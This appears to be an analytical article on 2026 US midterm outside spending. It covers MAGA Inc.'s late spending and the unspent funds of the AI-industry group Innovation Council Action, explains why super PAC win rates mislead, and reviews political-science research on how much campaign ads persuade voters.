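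MAGA Inc. made its first large purchase of the general election in early September, $10 million of ads in the Texas Senate race (Boak (2026), in *Trump's first major midterm money move*). In its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), the group reported on December 3 that it had paid out $471.2 million in 2026, including $170.7 million after October 14, and had $3.5 million left on November 23.

After waiting, MAGA Inc. sent most of its money to newer committees set up by Trump's allies, including $265 million to No Going Back PAC, which had formed in September. The delay probably made the money less effective. Super PACs can get lower rates by booking television time early, and Republican operatives complained to the Inquirer that MAGA Inc. had missed the chance to define candidates before voters made up their minds.

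MAGA Inc. spent hundreds of millions of dollars after early September, when an observer could have concluded that it would never spend. A group's silence can therefore be misleading. But MAGA Inc.'s balance was public, and there is no public evidence that Innovation Council Action had a comparable sum to release.

The records of Innovation Council Action's late gifts to Republican super PACs are incomplete, but MAGA Inc.'s December report also rules out a gift of tens of millions of dollars to MAGA Inc. between October 15 and November 23. MAGA Inc. would have been an obvious recipient, since Charles Gantt had worked for both groups, but it took in only $9.9 million from all its donors in that period. A gift of that size could still be in another super PAC's report.

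*The Trump PAC That’s Attacking a Democratic House Candidate* (Groz, 2026) reported that one of Trump's super PACs spent against Will Lawrence, a Democrat and leading critic of data centers who was challenging Representative Tom Barrett in Michigan. Barrett was in danger of losing, so the spending may have had nothing to do with AI. But it does show that Trump's allies could attack an opponent of the industry without a separate AI group.

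### Why win rates say little

A group's win rate reflects both the effect of its ads and its choice of races. Fairshake's rate is higher because it spends on safe seats, while spending on allies who are in trouble lowers a group's rate. Crypto companies spent $64 million in Ohio partly because they thought Senator Jon Husted might lose. He lost, but he might have lost by more without the money.

Across the whole election, 44% of the $3.2 billion in outside money spent on general election races with a known result supported the winner, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which used filings through November 13. Yet the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. Both can be true because groups spend small sums on many easy races and enormous sums on a few hard ones. Either figure alone can mislead, because neither measures how the spending affected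 the results.

Party explains much of the rest. WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, spent 100% of its money backing winners, compared with 3% for SLF PAC, its Republican counterpart, and 4% for No Going Back PAC. Better ads are unlikely to explain so large a gap. With the same ads in a good Republican year, the two sides' results might have been reversed.

Fairshake spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown in 2024 and he lost. The Argument described that campaign as proof that the method worked. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million against him and he won. He had a different opponent and the national political climate was far better for Democrats, so the comparison can't show that the ads had no effect in either year, but it suggests that they mattered less than the climate.

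### What political scientists have found about ads

Nobody can rerun an election without the money, so political scientists estimate its effect indirectly. *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Steven Levitt, 1994) compares House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, so that differences in their talent and appeal mostly cancel out. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, raised a candidate's vote share by about a third of a percentage point at most. That rate can't hold for large sums, because each additional ad does less than the one before. If it did, $10 million today would add roughly 13 points, which is far more than anyone sees.

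Experiments give more direct evidence. For *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw worked with Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas to randomize where and when its early ads ran. The ads raised Perry's support considerably, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. This is a reason to spend near the election, and it partly justifies MAGA Inc.'s timing.

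Kalla and Broockman (2018) were more pessimistic. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* combined 49 field experiments, and its best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. Most of those experiments tested mail, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about television ads. The effects were larger in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw 2022) found that television ads shift some votes, and more in races for Congress and state offices than for president, since voters already know presidential candidates well.

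These results suggest that advertising can decide a close race but rarely one with a clear favorite, and that a dollar usually has more effect in a primary than in a general election. The AI networks' early strategy of putting most of their money into contested primaries was therefore fairly sensible, though it produced no obvious policy victory in Manhattan.

### What another $100 million could have done

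If Innovation Council Action had spent its $100 million on the general election, it almost certainly would not have saved the Republican majorities. That would have added about 3% to the outside money in those races. MAGA Inc. had nearly five times as much and could not save the majorities either. Republicans finished at least six seats short of the 50 they needed to control the Senate with Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote, and nearly 40 short of a House majority even by the Associated Press's early estimate. Divided among those seats, $100 million is a little over $2 million each.

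The money might have saved a few Republicans. If five of the losing candidates were within a point of their opponents, another $20 million for each, spent on attack ads in October, could plausibly have saved one or two, although the airwaves were already crowded by then. Those members would have owed the group something, but they would have been in the minority.

Primaries offered better value, since $100 million would have been about twice what Leading the Future and Public First together spent on them. The group could have tried to defeat several Republicans who opposed preemption, as a warning to others, or protected those who supported it. But it announced itself on March 29, after Texas, North Carolina and Illinois had held their primaries, and it would have needed to act within weeks. Bores's race also shows the risk that a huge campaign against one candidate can draw an equally large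 one in the candidate's defense.

Any deterrent effect on lawmakers is much harder to judge from election results. White thinks lawmakers have much less reason to fear Fairshake after Ohio, and the same presumably applies to groups that copied it. But an incumbent in a safe seat may still prefer not to face $8 million of attack ads in a primary, regardless of how another candidate did in November.

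Donors to Innovation Council Action, if it had any large ones, could not have known in March how badly Republicans would do, so the results also don't show that they were wise to hold back. A Republican Senate still looked likely that spring, and spending $100 million to reward loyal senators would have seemed a much better investment than it does in hindsight.
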